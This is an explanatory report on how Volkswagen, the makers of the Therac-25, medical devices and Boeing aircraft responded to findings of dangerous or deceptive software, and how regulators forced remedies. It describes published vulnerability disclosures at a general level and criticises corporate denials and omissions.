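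Audi's 3.0-litre engines show how withholding certification can fail. In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 versions until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the smaller engines. Audi employees gave a false assurance on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The agency had the same power over these cars as over those with smaller engines, but it accepted the company's word.

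Better tests exposed defeat devices in the larger engines. On September 25, 2015, the EPA said it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen on November 2 that it had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg using a new approach in addition to the standard test cycles. The EPA issued a second notice of violation that day, and Volkswagen denied installing any forbidden software in the engines. On November 19, Audi admitted that one of its undisclosed functions was a defeat device, and it admitted more in 2016.

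Some employees had tried to destroy the evidence. In late August 2015, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It also agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

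### Regulators judge the repair

CARB made the case public and gave Volkswagen 45 business days to propose a recall. The company submitted a plan for the 2.0-litre cars in November 2015 and kept adding data to it, so CARB postponed its decision until January (CARB, 2015).

On January 12, 2016, CARB rejected the plan. CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* lists three main faults: the plan had gaps, described the repairs in too little detail for engineers to evaluate them, and did not adequately address the repairs' effect on the cars' performance, emissions and safety. The EPA agreed that Volkswagen had not submitted an approvable plan. In July, CARB also rejected the proposal for the 3.0-litre engines as "substantially deficient", according to Automotive Fleet's *California Rejects VW's 3.0L Diesel Fix* (2016).

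Volkswagen reached a settlement of up to $14.7 billion over the 2.0-litre cars in June 2016. Owners could sell their cars back to the company or keep them and wait for an approved repair. According to CARB, the repair had to meet about 60 pages of standards and criteria in the court-approved agreement. Volkswagen could no longer decide for itself what counted as fixed, as it had done when it offered Passat owners an update.

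EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the dates of the decisions that followed:

- January 2017: The EPA and CARB approved the first repair, for 2.0-litre cars from the 2015 model year.
- May 2017: They approved one for 2012 to 2014 Passats with automatic gearboxes.
- July 2017: They approved one for 2009 to 2014 Jettas, Golfs, Beetles and Audi A3s.
- September 2017: They rejected one for 2012 to 2014 Passats with manual gearboxes.
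- October and December 2017: They approved repairs for 3.0-litre sport utility vehicles and passenger cars.

This scrutiny was slow. Sixteen months passed between the admission and the first approved repair, and many older cars waited nearly two years. The EPA had told owners that the cars were not a safety hazard and remained legal to drive, so those still on the road kept polluting. Buybacks could limit this pollution by removing cars without waiting for a repair, and Volkswagen paid California more than $1.2 billion to offset the excess NOx, including future emissions. To review repairs faster, regulators would have had to rely more heavily on the technical claims of a company that had misled them for over a year.

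## How did makers of medical devices respond to reports of dangerous software?

Unlike Volkswagen, which denied a finding it knew to be true, makers of medical devices have more often denied findings because they did not believe them. In 1985 and 1986, hospitals told Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that its Therac-25 radiation machine might have burned their patients. AECL insisted this was impossible until a hospital physicist made the machine fail on demand. Makers of insulin pumps and pacemaker equipment later admitted flaws more readily but called the risk low, and some never repaired the devices patients were using.

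### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons, either directly or by turning the beam into X-rays, which reach deeper into the body. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam's path, either a target and the filter for X-rays or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the high-current beam meant for X-rays could hit the patient at almost full strength.

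AECL's older radiation therapy machine, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent radiation overdoses. On the Therac-25, the company relied mostly on software that one programmer had written over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. In it, the company put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

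*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. AECL, the manufacturer, had installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, the unit hospitals used at the time.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
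| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Said the suspected fault was not possible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Blamed a switch and modified it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Said neither the machine nor the operator could have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
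| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, when AECL reproduced the fault | Accepted that the software was at fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Found a second software error |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses, and the second Yakima patient died of complications related to his.

AECL's engineers could not make the machines fail, and the company treated this as evidence that the machines were safe. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it. The engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued that November, but AECL still did not investigate.

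In Hamilton, AECL suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, although its tests of the switch were inconclusive. It redesigned that part and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff at Yakima had modified their machine as AECL asked, so when a patient later developed a striped burn, they relied on this claim and wrongly ruled out an overdose.

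AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, and the physicist at Tyler remembered being told the same. This was untrue, since AECL had run a recall because of the Hamilton accident. Each hospital therefore assessed its own case as if it were the first.

### The physicist who reproduced the fault

After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and found nothing. An independent firm ruled out an electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on April 7, 1986. Four days later it overdosed another patient, and the screen again displayed "Malfunction 54", a code the operator's manual did not explain.

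The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated her steps until the code came back, and found that the speed of typing was what mattered. The fault worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, filled in the rest of the prescription and reached the bottom of the screen.
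2. The program began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom.
4. The program looked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet. It missed the correction and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
5. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
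6. The screen showed the corrected prescription and reported that the beam was ready.

The beam then overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so in the first Tyler accident the display showed a large underdose. The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam a second time.

When an AECL engineer tried Hager's procedure the next day, he could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster. An operator who had entered hundreds of prescriptions typed at that speed naturally. AECL knew the code and could have checked it for errors of this kind, but it lacked the operator's account of what she had done. Until then, it had given hospitals little reason to seek such an account.

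### From a taped-over key to a safer machine

AECL's first remedy, sent to hospitals in a letter on April 15, 1986, was to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape the switch underneath so that nobody could use it. The FDA found the letter inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the danger. On May 2 the agency declared the machine defective, demanded a plan to correct it, and ordered AECL to notify its customers again.

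The FDA had first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. Hospitals did not have to report accidents at the time, and a congressional watchdog later estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

The FDA and AECL then argued over the plan for more than a year, while the hospitals kept treating patients. The FDA asked for a documented test plan, and AECL replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the software and hardware over many years. In January 1987 the second Yakima overdose exposed a different error. The program used a counter to mark that it still had to check the turntable, but the counter could not go above 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed a button when the counter was at zero, and the patient received thousands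 of rads instead of 86.

An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but nobody had installed them yet. Like Volkswagen's diesels, the Therac-25 stayed in use during a slow review, and AECL's temporary fix did not protect patients from errors that nobody had found.

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine for routine treatment. The halt lasted until August. AECL's final plan corrected the known errors and added hardware protections that did not depend on the software. One new circuit shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor tracked the turntable's position. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked for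 one that November.

Hardware safeguards mattered more than fixing any one bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found that the older Therac-20 had the same editing error. When his students made odd corrections at the keyboard, the machine blew fuses, and its protective circuits kept the beam off. An FDA official wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem in the Therac-25, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

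Hospitals had a large part in this. In 1986 they formed a users' group, where they complained that AECL gave them incomplete information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some members had already added their own safety devices, including a circuit that AECL called redundant. At a meeting in March 1987, users, AECL and regulators from both countries went through all six accidents and agreed on a ranked list of changes. Gordon Symonds, who had analysed the machine for the Canadian regulator, said they reached a consensus in one day.

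AECL still refused to show users its source code and postponed some of their requests, but it included three of their hardware changes in the plan. Leveson and Turner give the users most of the credit. The record largely supports this view, since AECL had left out the turntable sensor for more than a year while only one clinic and the Canadian regulator were asking for it. However, the legal pressure on AECL came from the FDA.

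### Four later cases

Later researchers who reported vulnerabilities had no burned patients to cite as evidence, so they had to persuade manufacturers with demonstrations. Two of the four cases below concern insulin pumps, which diabetics wear. The other two concern infusion pumps, which hospitals use to give drugs through a drip, and programmers, which doctors use to adjust implanted pacemakers and defibrillators.

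| | Medtronic insulin pumps | Hospira infusion pumps | Animas insulin pump | Medtronic programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | August 2011 | 2014 | April 2016 | 2017 |
| First known reply | Not really a security problem | None for months, according to the researcher | Opened a complaint file within four days | Existing controls are sufficient |
| Proof at issue | Lack of any attack outside a laboratory | Joint confirmation with the researcher | Joint validation with the researcher | Live demonstration and a review with the FDA |
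| Regulator's act | FDA warning alongside the recall, 2019 | FDA advice to stop using one model, 2015 | FDA received the report | FDA approved a network block, 2018 |
| Final remedy | Replacement pumps | Retirement, planned since 2013 | Letters with protective settings | Block, then a repaired network in 2020 |

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at a conference in August 2011 that he could take control of an insulin pump by radio. *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* (Robertson, 2011) reports that Radcliffe at first withheld the maker's name and his exact technique. VentureBeat reported that a Medtronic engineer was available at the talk, but five days later the company posted a statement playing down the problem. The Department of Homeland Security contacted Medtronic on August 12 and got no response. Radcliffe then named the company.

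Medtronic mainly answered that it knew of no incident outside laboratory experiments in more than 30 years of wireless devices, according to MassDevice's *Medtronic on insulin pump hacker* (2011). The company also disputed the vulnerability's severity and called the risk of deliberate manipulation "extremely low", according to MITRE's *CVE-2011-3386* (2011), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

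That risk may well have been low, but the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of this, because an overdose of insulin caused by an attack may look like a patient's mistake in calculating a dose. Researchers told the Star Tribune in 2018 that a covert attack on a device would be hard to verify.

Medtronic recalled the pumps in June 2019, almost eight years after the talk. By then two other researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, had reported further weaknesses. MassDevice reported that after months of discussions without a fix, they built a smartphone app to show how an attack could kill. Medtronic (2019) credited them in its announcement, along with earlier work by Radcliffe and others. All four models in the 2011 catalogue entry were on the recall list, so at least some patients had worn a pump with a publicly known weakness for the whole period between the talk and the recall.

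The recall offered a replacement because Medtronic could not update the old models, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). Only about 4,000 Americans still used them by then (American Hospital Association, 2019), so waiting probably made the recall much cheaper.

Hospira's case ended in a similar way. Rios reported flaws in its infusion pumps to the US government in 2014 and said he heard nothing from the company for months. The FDA flagged two of Hospira's LifeCare models in May 2015, according to Campus Safety's *FDA Urges Hospitals to Stop Using Pumps Due to Hacking Vulnerabilities* (2015). On July 31 the agency strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using another model, the Symbiq. The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that Hospira and Rios had both confirmed someone on a hospital's network could change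 the dose, though the FDA knew of no case of this happening.

The advice was unusually strong, but MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* points out that Hospira had already announced the Symbiq's retirement in May 2013. For the pumps still in use, the company offered software that closed the open access ports. The FDA's action moved hospitals off a dangerous pump sooner, but it is little evidence of whether the agency would have done the same to a product that Hospira still wanted to sell.

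### How Medtronic changed its mind about its programmers

The CareLink 2090 programmer downloaded software from Medtronic over the internet without checking that it was genuine. Rios and Butts sent the company a report in 2017 and told DIGIT that Medtronic took ten months to vet it. In February 2018, Medtronic considered its existing controls sufficient, found no new safety risk and planned no product update, according to *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial security. ICS-CERT also stated that attackers could not exploit the flaws remotely.

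Rios and Butts disagreed and demonstrated the attack at a conference in August. Rios told the Star Tribune that they could modify the software on a pacemaker itself. In October, after a further review with the FDA and the two researchers, Medtronic reversed its position and conceded in *CareLink 2090 and CareLink Encore 29901 programmers* (2018) that an attacker might exploit some of the flaws remotely and that patients could be harmed.

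Star Tribune's *Medtronic cuts cyber access to vulnerable devices* (2018) reports that Medtronic acknowledged its first responses were too slow. On October 5, 2018, the FDA approved a block that cut the programmers off from the update network. Medtronic staff then had to visit clinics and install updates from a secured USB drive. The company restored the network in January 2020 after making the downloads safer, and it wrote to hospitals about the changes (Medtronic, 2020).

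This looks like a real fix, since the block removed the remote route for every connected programmer and the later work let Medtronic reopen it. The fix took about three years from the report. Medtronic accepted that the flaws described in the researchers' first account were real. Most of the dispute was over whether those flaws could hurt a patient, and the company changed its answer only after a public demonstration and a review it conducted with others.

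### Did Animas repair its pump?

Animas, a Johnson & Johnson company, is well regarded for how it handled a report in 2016. Radcliffe, by then at the security firm Rapid7, had found that the remote control for Animas's OneTouch Ping pump sent unencrypted commands, so an attacker could copy the signals and trigger a dose of insulin. Rapid7's *R7-2016-07* (2016) gives the dates. Radcliffe first tried to reach the company on April 14 and sent the details on April 21. Animas opened its complaint process on April 25, worked with him over the summer to confirm the flaws, and supplied protective measures on September 21. Both sides made the flaws public on October 4.

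Anderson reports in *Patients Warned of Animas Insulin Pump Security Vulnerabilities* that Johnson & Johnson sent a warning to 114,000 users in the United States and Canada. Radcliffe told SC Magazine that he felt very comfortable with the response. He also wrote that he would let his own children use the pump if their doctors recommended one, and that neither company had paid him.

But Animas did not repair the pump. SecurityWeek reported that the company planned no software update, although standard encryption would have solved the problem. Patients could block the attack completely by switching off the pump's radio, but then they could not use the remote control. According to JVN, a Japanese vulnerability database, those who kept using the remote could set a limit on doses and turn on a vibrating alert. The alert helps only if the patient notices it in time to cancel the dose.

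By the three tests of a genuine fix, the result is mixed. The warning reached users, and switching off the radio would hold up under testing. But the hazard remained in every pump whose owner did nothing, and there seems to be no public count of how many owners changed their settings. Animas said an attacker would have to be close to the pump, while Rapid7, which found the flaw, believed someone with amateur radio equipment could attack from one or two kilometres away.

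Animas deserves its reputation for how it treated the researcher and its patients. Medtronic gave similar advice about a remote control in August 2018, telling patients to disable the feature when they were not using it. But Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) says that only users with pumps under warranty received this advice. The company extended the recall to all 31,310 affected remotes in 2021, Fierce Biotech reported, and told owners to stop using them. Owners of the oldest devices had waited three years longer for the warning, even though a pump's warranty status does not affect whether an attacker can reach it.

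### Why devices are hard to fix

Many older devices accepted any radio signal in the right format. Adding authentication, a check that a command comes from an approved sender, may require changes at both ends of the link and more capacity than an old device has. The researcher Barnaby Jack told CardioSource WorldNews (*Hack Attacks*, 2012) that implanted pacemakers and defibrillators used no encryption and required no authentication. The Animas remote and pump exchanged a key when a patient first paired them, but they sent it unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could copy it.

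Replacing an implant requires surgery, and even a software update carries some risk. When Abbott updated about 465,000 St. Jude pacemakers in the United States in 2017, each patient had to visit a clinic. The pacemaker ran in a backup mode for about three minutes during the update, and there was a small chance that it would stop working completely. If an update is faulty, a patient who depends on the pacemaker may not be able to wait for another, as a phone user usually can.

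Manufacturers also have to show that a change has not broken anything else. Medtronic told the HIPAA Journal that development and validation take significant time and that regulators must review an update before the company can distribute it. The Therac-25 shows why these checks are sensible. While reviewing AECL's correction for the Tyler accidents, the FDA noticed test results that appeared to show the correction failing. AECL then found that a technician had filled in the test form incorrectly.

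These difficulties explain slow repairs much better than slow warnings. AECL needed time to design a new safety circuit, but it could have phoned the hospital in Yakima to tell it about the accident in Hamilton.

### Can a warning do more harm than the flaw?

Manufacturers argue that publicizing a flaw can harm patients, because a frightened diabetic may stop using a pump, and poor control of blood sugar is a far more common danger than hacking. Medtronic (2013) made a related point, saying it would consider extra security measures if they did not compromise the therapy.

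Some patients and researchers agreed. MD+DI's *Insulin Pump Hacking* reports that diabetic bloggers criticised Radcliffe over his 2011 talk because they feared the publicity would slow the FDA's approval of new devices. Radcliffe recalled being overwhelmed by worried patients after the talk. In 2016 he wrote that taking a pump away from a diabetic because of the Animas flaws would be like never flying because a plane might crash.

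The FDA seems to weigh each device separately. *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) told users of the old pumps to switch to a newer model. When researchers found weaknesses in the radio link of Medtronic's implanted defibrillators, the FDA advised patients and doctors to keep using them while the company prepared updates. A patient can exchange a pump without surgery, but not an implanted defibrillator, so the same kind of flaw can justify different advice.

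The worry that a warning will scare patients away from treatment is a good reason to word it carefully and to tell patients what they should keep doing, but not a good reason to say nothing. Animas warned everyone and told them to continue treatment, and Radcliffe endorsed the advice. Reassurance can also lead to injuries. Yakima's staff stopped suspecting the Therac-25 after AECL told them how safe it was.

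### Medtronic's heart monitors in 2025 and 2026

Medtronic now treats outside researchers very differently. In *Product security and cybersecurity*, it publicly thanks dozens of them, including Radcliffe, Rios and Butts. In June 2025 the company began sending security updates to two models of its MyCareLink monitor, which passes data from a patient's implanted heart device to the clinic. According to a Medtronic bulletin updated in May 2026, an attacker would have to physically tamper with the monitor and could not directly harm the patient, but might steal data or alter how the monitor works.

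In 2018 Medtronic at first declined to update its programmers, partly because an attacker would need physical access to them. In 2025 it updated the monitors, even though an attacker would need physical access to those too. The comparison makes the company look a little better than it should, because the monitor sits outside the body and a failed update would not affect a patient's heartbeat.

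## How did aircraft makers respond to findings about their software?

Aviation regulators can order a software correction for thousands of aircraft almost overnight. In the clearest examples, the finding came from inside the aviation safety system, either from a manufacturer's laboratory or from an incident on a scheduled flight. A security researcher who reported flaws in the Boeing 787's software in 2019 got quick replies, but Boeing never showed him why it thought an attack was impossible. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show that the system can also fail its own pilots and engineers, because the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to explain how the aircraft worked.

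### Leaked code from the Boeing 787

In September 2018 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, used a Google search to find an unprotected Boeing server that held software for the 787 and the 737. IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) reports that Boeing answered his warning in under two hours, said it already knew about the leak, and closed it within about a day.

Santamarta began to study the 787 code the following April. The aircraft has three data networks. One carries passenger entertainment and outside links such as airport Wi-Fi, another serves the crew and maintenance staff, and the third carries the avionics, the electronics that control the flight. These networks are not physically isolated. The FAA had recognized this risk in 2008 and set special conditions for the 787 because the agency's existing rules did not cover such a design.

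The software Santamarta examined runs on a Honeywell computer that handles crew information and maintenance. He found errors that could let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory, and he described an attack with five steps:

1. Take over a device on the open network, such as the entertainment system.
2. Reach the maintenance computer through a connection that the firewall allows.
3. Send it data that overflow its memory and make it run the attacker's code.
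4. Use another flaw to gain full control of the computer and change its firewall rules.
5. Send messages on to the avionics network.

Even then, the attacker could reach only the systems that a separate module was configured to allow. IOActive thought an attacker might deceive maintenance staff, start unexpected tests, or try to install malicious software in critical parts. According to the slides for Santamarta's talk, also called *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (Santamarta, 2019), integrity checks could prevent such an installation.

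Santamarta worked all this out by reading code. Unlike Miller and Valasek, who had a Jeep, he had no 787 and no laboratory copy of its systems. IOActive said it never considered testing without a safe environment, so neither he nor IOActive knew whether the attack would work.

### Boeing's denial

IOActive contacted Honeywell on May 9, 2019, and Honeywell replied in 31 minutes. Honeywell told Boeing, and the three companies communicated at least weekly after that. In July, Boeing and Honeywell confirmed that the flaws were in the code. Boeing did not consider them exploitable, because it could not build a working attack and had other protections in place.

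Santamarta presented his work in August. Boeing said in a statement carried by ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019) that it had tested the scenarios in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that defences elsewhere in the network blocked them. It accused IOActive of using "rudimentary tools" and of an "irresponsible presentation". The FAA said it was satisfied with the assessment of the issue, but that it does not disclose details of manufacturers' protections. It added that nobody had reported an accident or incident caused by such an attack on a commercial aircraft.

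Boeing described its defences differently to different people. According to Santamarta's slides, the company told IOActive about protections that a compiler adds when it turns source code into a working program. Santamarta looked for these in the leaked version and found none. In The Register's *WTF is Boeing on?*, Boeing engineers described hardware filters that let data pass between networks but not commands, and said the company had fixed the bugs anyway. According to the slides, however, Boeing and Honeywell had confirmed the flaws in the current code. These accounts could all be true if Boeing had corrected a newer version, but the company would not tell IOActive which version it had tested.

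Neither side has proved its case in public. Santamarta has not shown that his attack works on a real 787, or that it could affect the controls in flight. Boeing has not released its test plan, its results or a description of its defences that an outsider could check. It also declined IOActive's offer to help reproduce the flaws in Boeing's laboratory. Hospira and Animas, by contrast, confirmed the flaws in their pumps together with the researchers.

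The FAA's statement would be stronger evidence if the agency had tested the aircraft itself, but it did not say that it had. In a 2020 study that Santamarta later quoted, FAA officials explained that inspectors do not search system schematics for cybersecurity problems and instead rely on the manufacturer to identify them and explain the test results.

Boeing's denial did not convince security specialists. Schneier (2019) said in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787* that he would bet money that Boeing was wrong. The researchers Greenberg consulted for *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts* were more cautious. They thought a full attack on the most sensitive systems was far from a material threat, but that the flaws showed a troubling lack of attention to security. Their view is better supported, because Boeing admitted the flaws were in the code and evidence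 for a complete attack is missing.

### The non-disclosure agreement

Boeing had asked for a formal agreement before it would share technical details, and IOActive signed one. In a 2022 post on his blog Reversemode, *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things*, Santamarta called signing the "wrong decision" because no technical discussions followed and the agreement limited how he could defend his work. He did not publish its terms, so readers cannot judge how restrictive they were, but IOActive's 2019 paper also says that Boeing withheld the details after the signing.

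Santamarta had already clashed with the industry over satellite equipment. On a Norwegian flight in November 2017, he noticed that the onboard network was reachable from the internet. *Last Call for SATCOM Security* (Santamarta, 2018) reported that the problem affected hundreds of aircraft, that attackers could interfere with passengers' Wi-Fi, and that the affected airlines had since closed the exposure. The Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Aviation ISAC), an industry association for cybersecurity, had reviewed the work. A month after his talk, its director told Congress about an unnamed researcher who had "sensationalized" a claim to be able to hack a plane (*Testimony of Jeffrey L Troy*, 2018). Santamarta took this to mean him. If he was right, the criticism was unfair to the paper, which had said there was no safety risk to aviation.

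Relations later improved, at least for some researchers. Santamarta credits Boeing with changing its approach to researchers after the 787 dispute, though he says the company never contacted him again. Pen Test Partners' *Vulnerability disclosure in aviation* reports that Boeing has helped the firm press an unresponsive supplier, and that the Aviation ISAC has moved on from its disputes over non-disclosure agreements. Santamarta did not benefit when he reported flaws in a certified cockpit system to its maker, Collins, in 2021. He says Collins avoided technical discussion and kept IOActive from testing the flaws in a controlled setting. He then gave up aviation research.

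### The software that pushed the 737 MAX down

The 737 MAX's software could endanger a flight without anyone attacking it. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

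MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but a high reading from either one could make MCAS push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing asked the FAA only hours later for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Boeing pilot who made the request said MCAS worked only far outside normal flight. The investigators could not establish whether he knew about the extension to lower speeds. The FAA agreed to the omission.

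Some Boeing employees noticed possible problems with MCAS. In June 2016 one asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and an engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer wrote that a pilot trying to counteract MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. They reported several warnings to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again with the faulty sensor.

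### What Boeing told pilots

On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It described the repeated nose-down movements but did not mention MCAS. It directed pilots to an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off the motor. The FAA made the instructions binding the next day in an emergency airworthiness directive. The agency later explained that it had removed MCAS from its draft because an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency.

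Pilots objected that they could not prepare for a system they did not know existed. Dan Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, called Boeing's silence a "huge error of omission". Boeing had described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in a 2014 presentation, before the redesign, but references to it were later removed from documents for airlines at Boeing's request. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA stressed the Lion Air crew's mistakes more than the design.

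The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States and took part in both foreign inquiries, found a weakness in the case against the crew. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement. Boeing tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator while pilots responded, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that such a reading sets off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

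In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the bulletin advised. But MCAS had already pushed the nose so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The motor apparently came back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The November directive had reached airlines within days, but it relied on pilots to manage the hazard instead of removing it from the aircraft.

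### The warning that worked on one aircraft in five

Boeing also knew before either crash that an alert related to these sensors did not work on most of the fleet. The alert was supposed to light up when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It was standard equipment on every MAX, but a software error made it depend on a separate display that airlines had to buy as an extra. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had that display. The House committee reconstructed what happened:

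- July 2015: Boeing tested and accepted the supplier's software without noticing the error.
- August 2017: Boeing discovered the error, three months after the MAX entered airline service.
- Autumn 2017: Boeing put off the correction until 2020. One employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. The company prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it.
- August 2018: Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air that described a working alert.
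- November 2018: After the crash, Boeing's bulletin listed the alert with the words "if the AOA indicator option is installed".
- May 2019: Following press reports, Boeing published a statement that blamed the supplier's software.

By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. It argued that the alert gave only supplementary information and that safety did not depend on it. The FAA agreed that its rules did not require the alert, but said every MAX had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

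The alert could have shown the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight, and then the mechanics, that the sensors disagreed, though it would not have stopped MCAS. Boeing's argument may justify waiting for a scheduled software update, but it doesn't explain why the company kept the error from airlines whose manuals described the alert as working.

The FAA did not learn of the error when Boeing found it, partly because the agency had delegated some of its oversight to Boeing employees. One of these employees approved the delay. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in such roles said they had experienced undue pressure. An employee who finds a hazard can see design records that an outsider cannot, but still needs someone independent to act on the finding.

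### Grounding and redesign

China grounded the MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on March 12. The United States was among the last to act, on March 13, when the FAA cited new satellite data and crash-site evidence linking the two accidents. Until the second crash, regulators had not overridden Boeing's view that the aircraft could fly safely while the company prepared the new software.

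The FAA ended its grounding 20 months later, in November 2020, with a directive that required changes before each aircraft could return to service. The main ones were:

- MCAS had to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed significantly.
- It could act only once each time the angle of attack became too high, and never so strongly that pilots could not counter it with the control column.
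- The sensor alert had to work on every aircraft.
- Airlines had to separate some of the stabiliser's wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.
- Pilots had to follow revised emergency procedures and train in a simulator.

The NTSB had also wanted Boeing to test how pilots handled several alarms at once and, according to Aerospace America, to do so before the MAX returned to service. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had airline crews try the proposed training in simulators. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021.

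This repair was far better than the 2018 directive because it removed the dependence on a single sensor, so safety no longer required the crew to diagnose a problem instantly. Like AECL's hardware protections for the Therac-25, it came only after people had died and regulators had told operators to stop using the product.

### How an airworthiness directive works

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive identifies the aircraft, the hazard, the required action and the deadline. Normally the agency publishes a proposal and invites comments, but it can skip this step if waiting would be too dangerous. In an emergency it sends the directive straight to owners and operators.

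The regulator that oversees an aircraft's design usually issues the directive first, and regulators elsewhere adopt it. An airline may not fly an aircraft after missing a directive's deadline. Recalls of cars and insulin pumps rarely get as large a share of the affected products fixed, partly because a car owner can ignore a recall letter.

In 2015 Boeing told the FAA about a fault in the 787's generator control units that it had found in laboratory tests. Each unit's software contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, causing the unit to shut down. If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, they could all shut down together and cut the aircraft's alternating-current power, even in flight.

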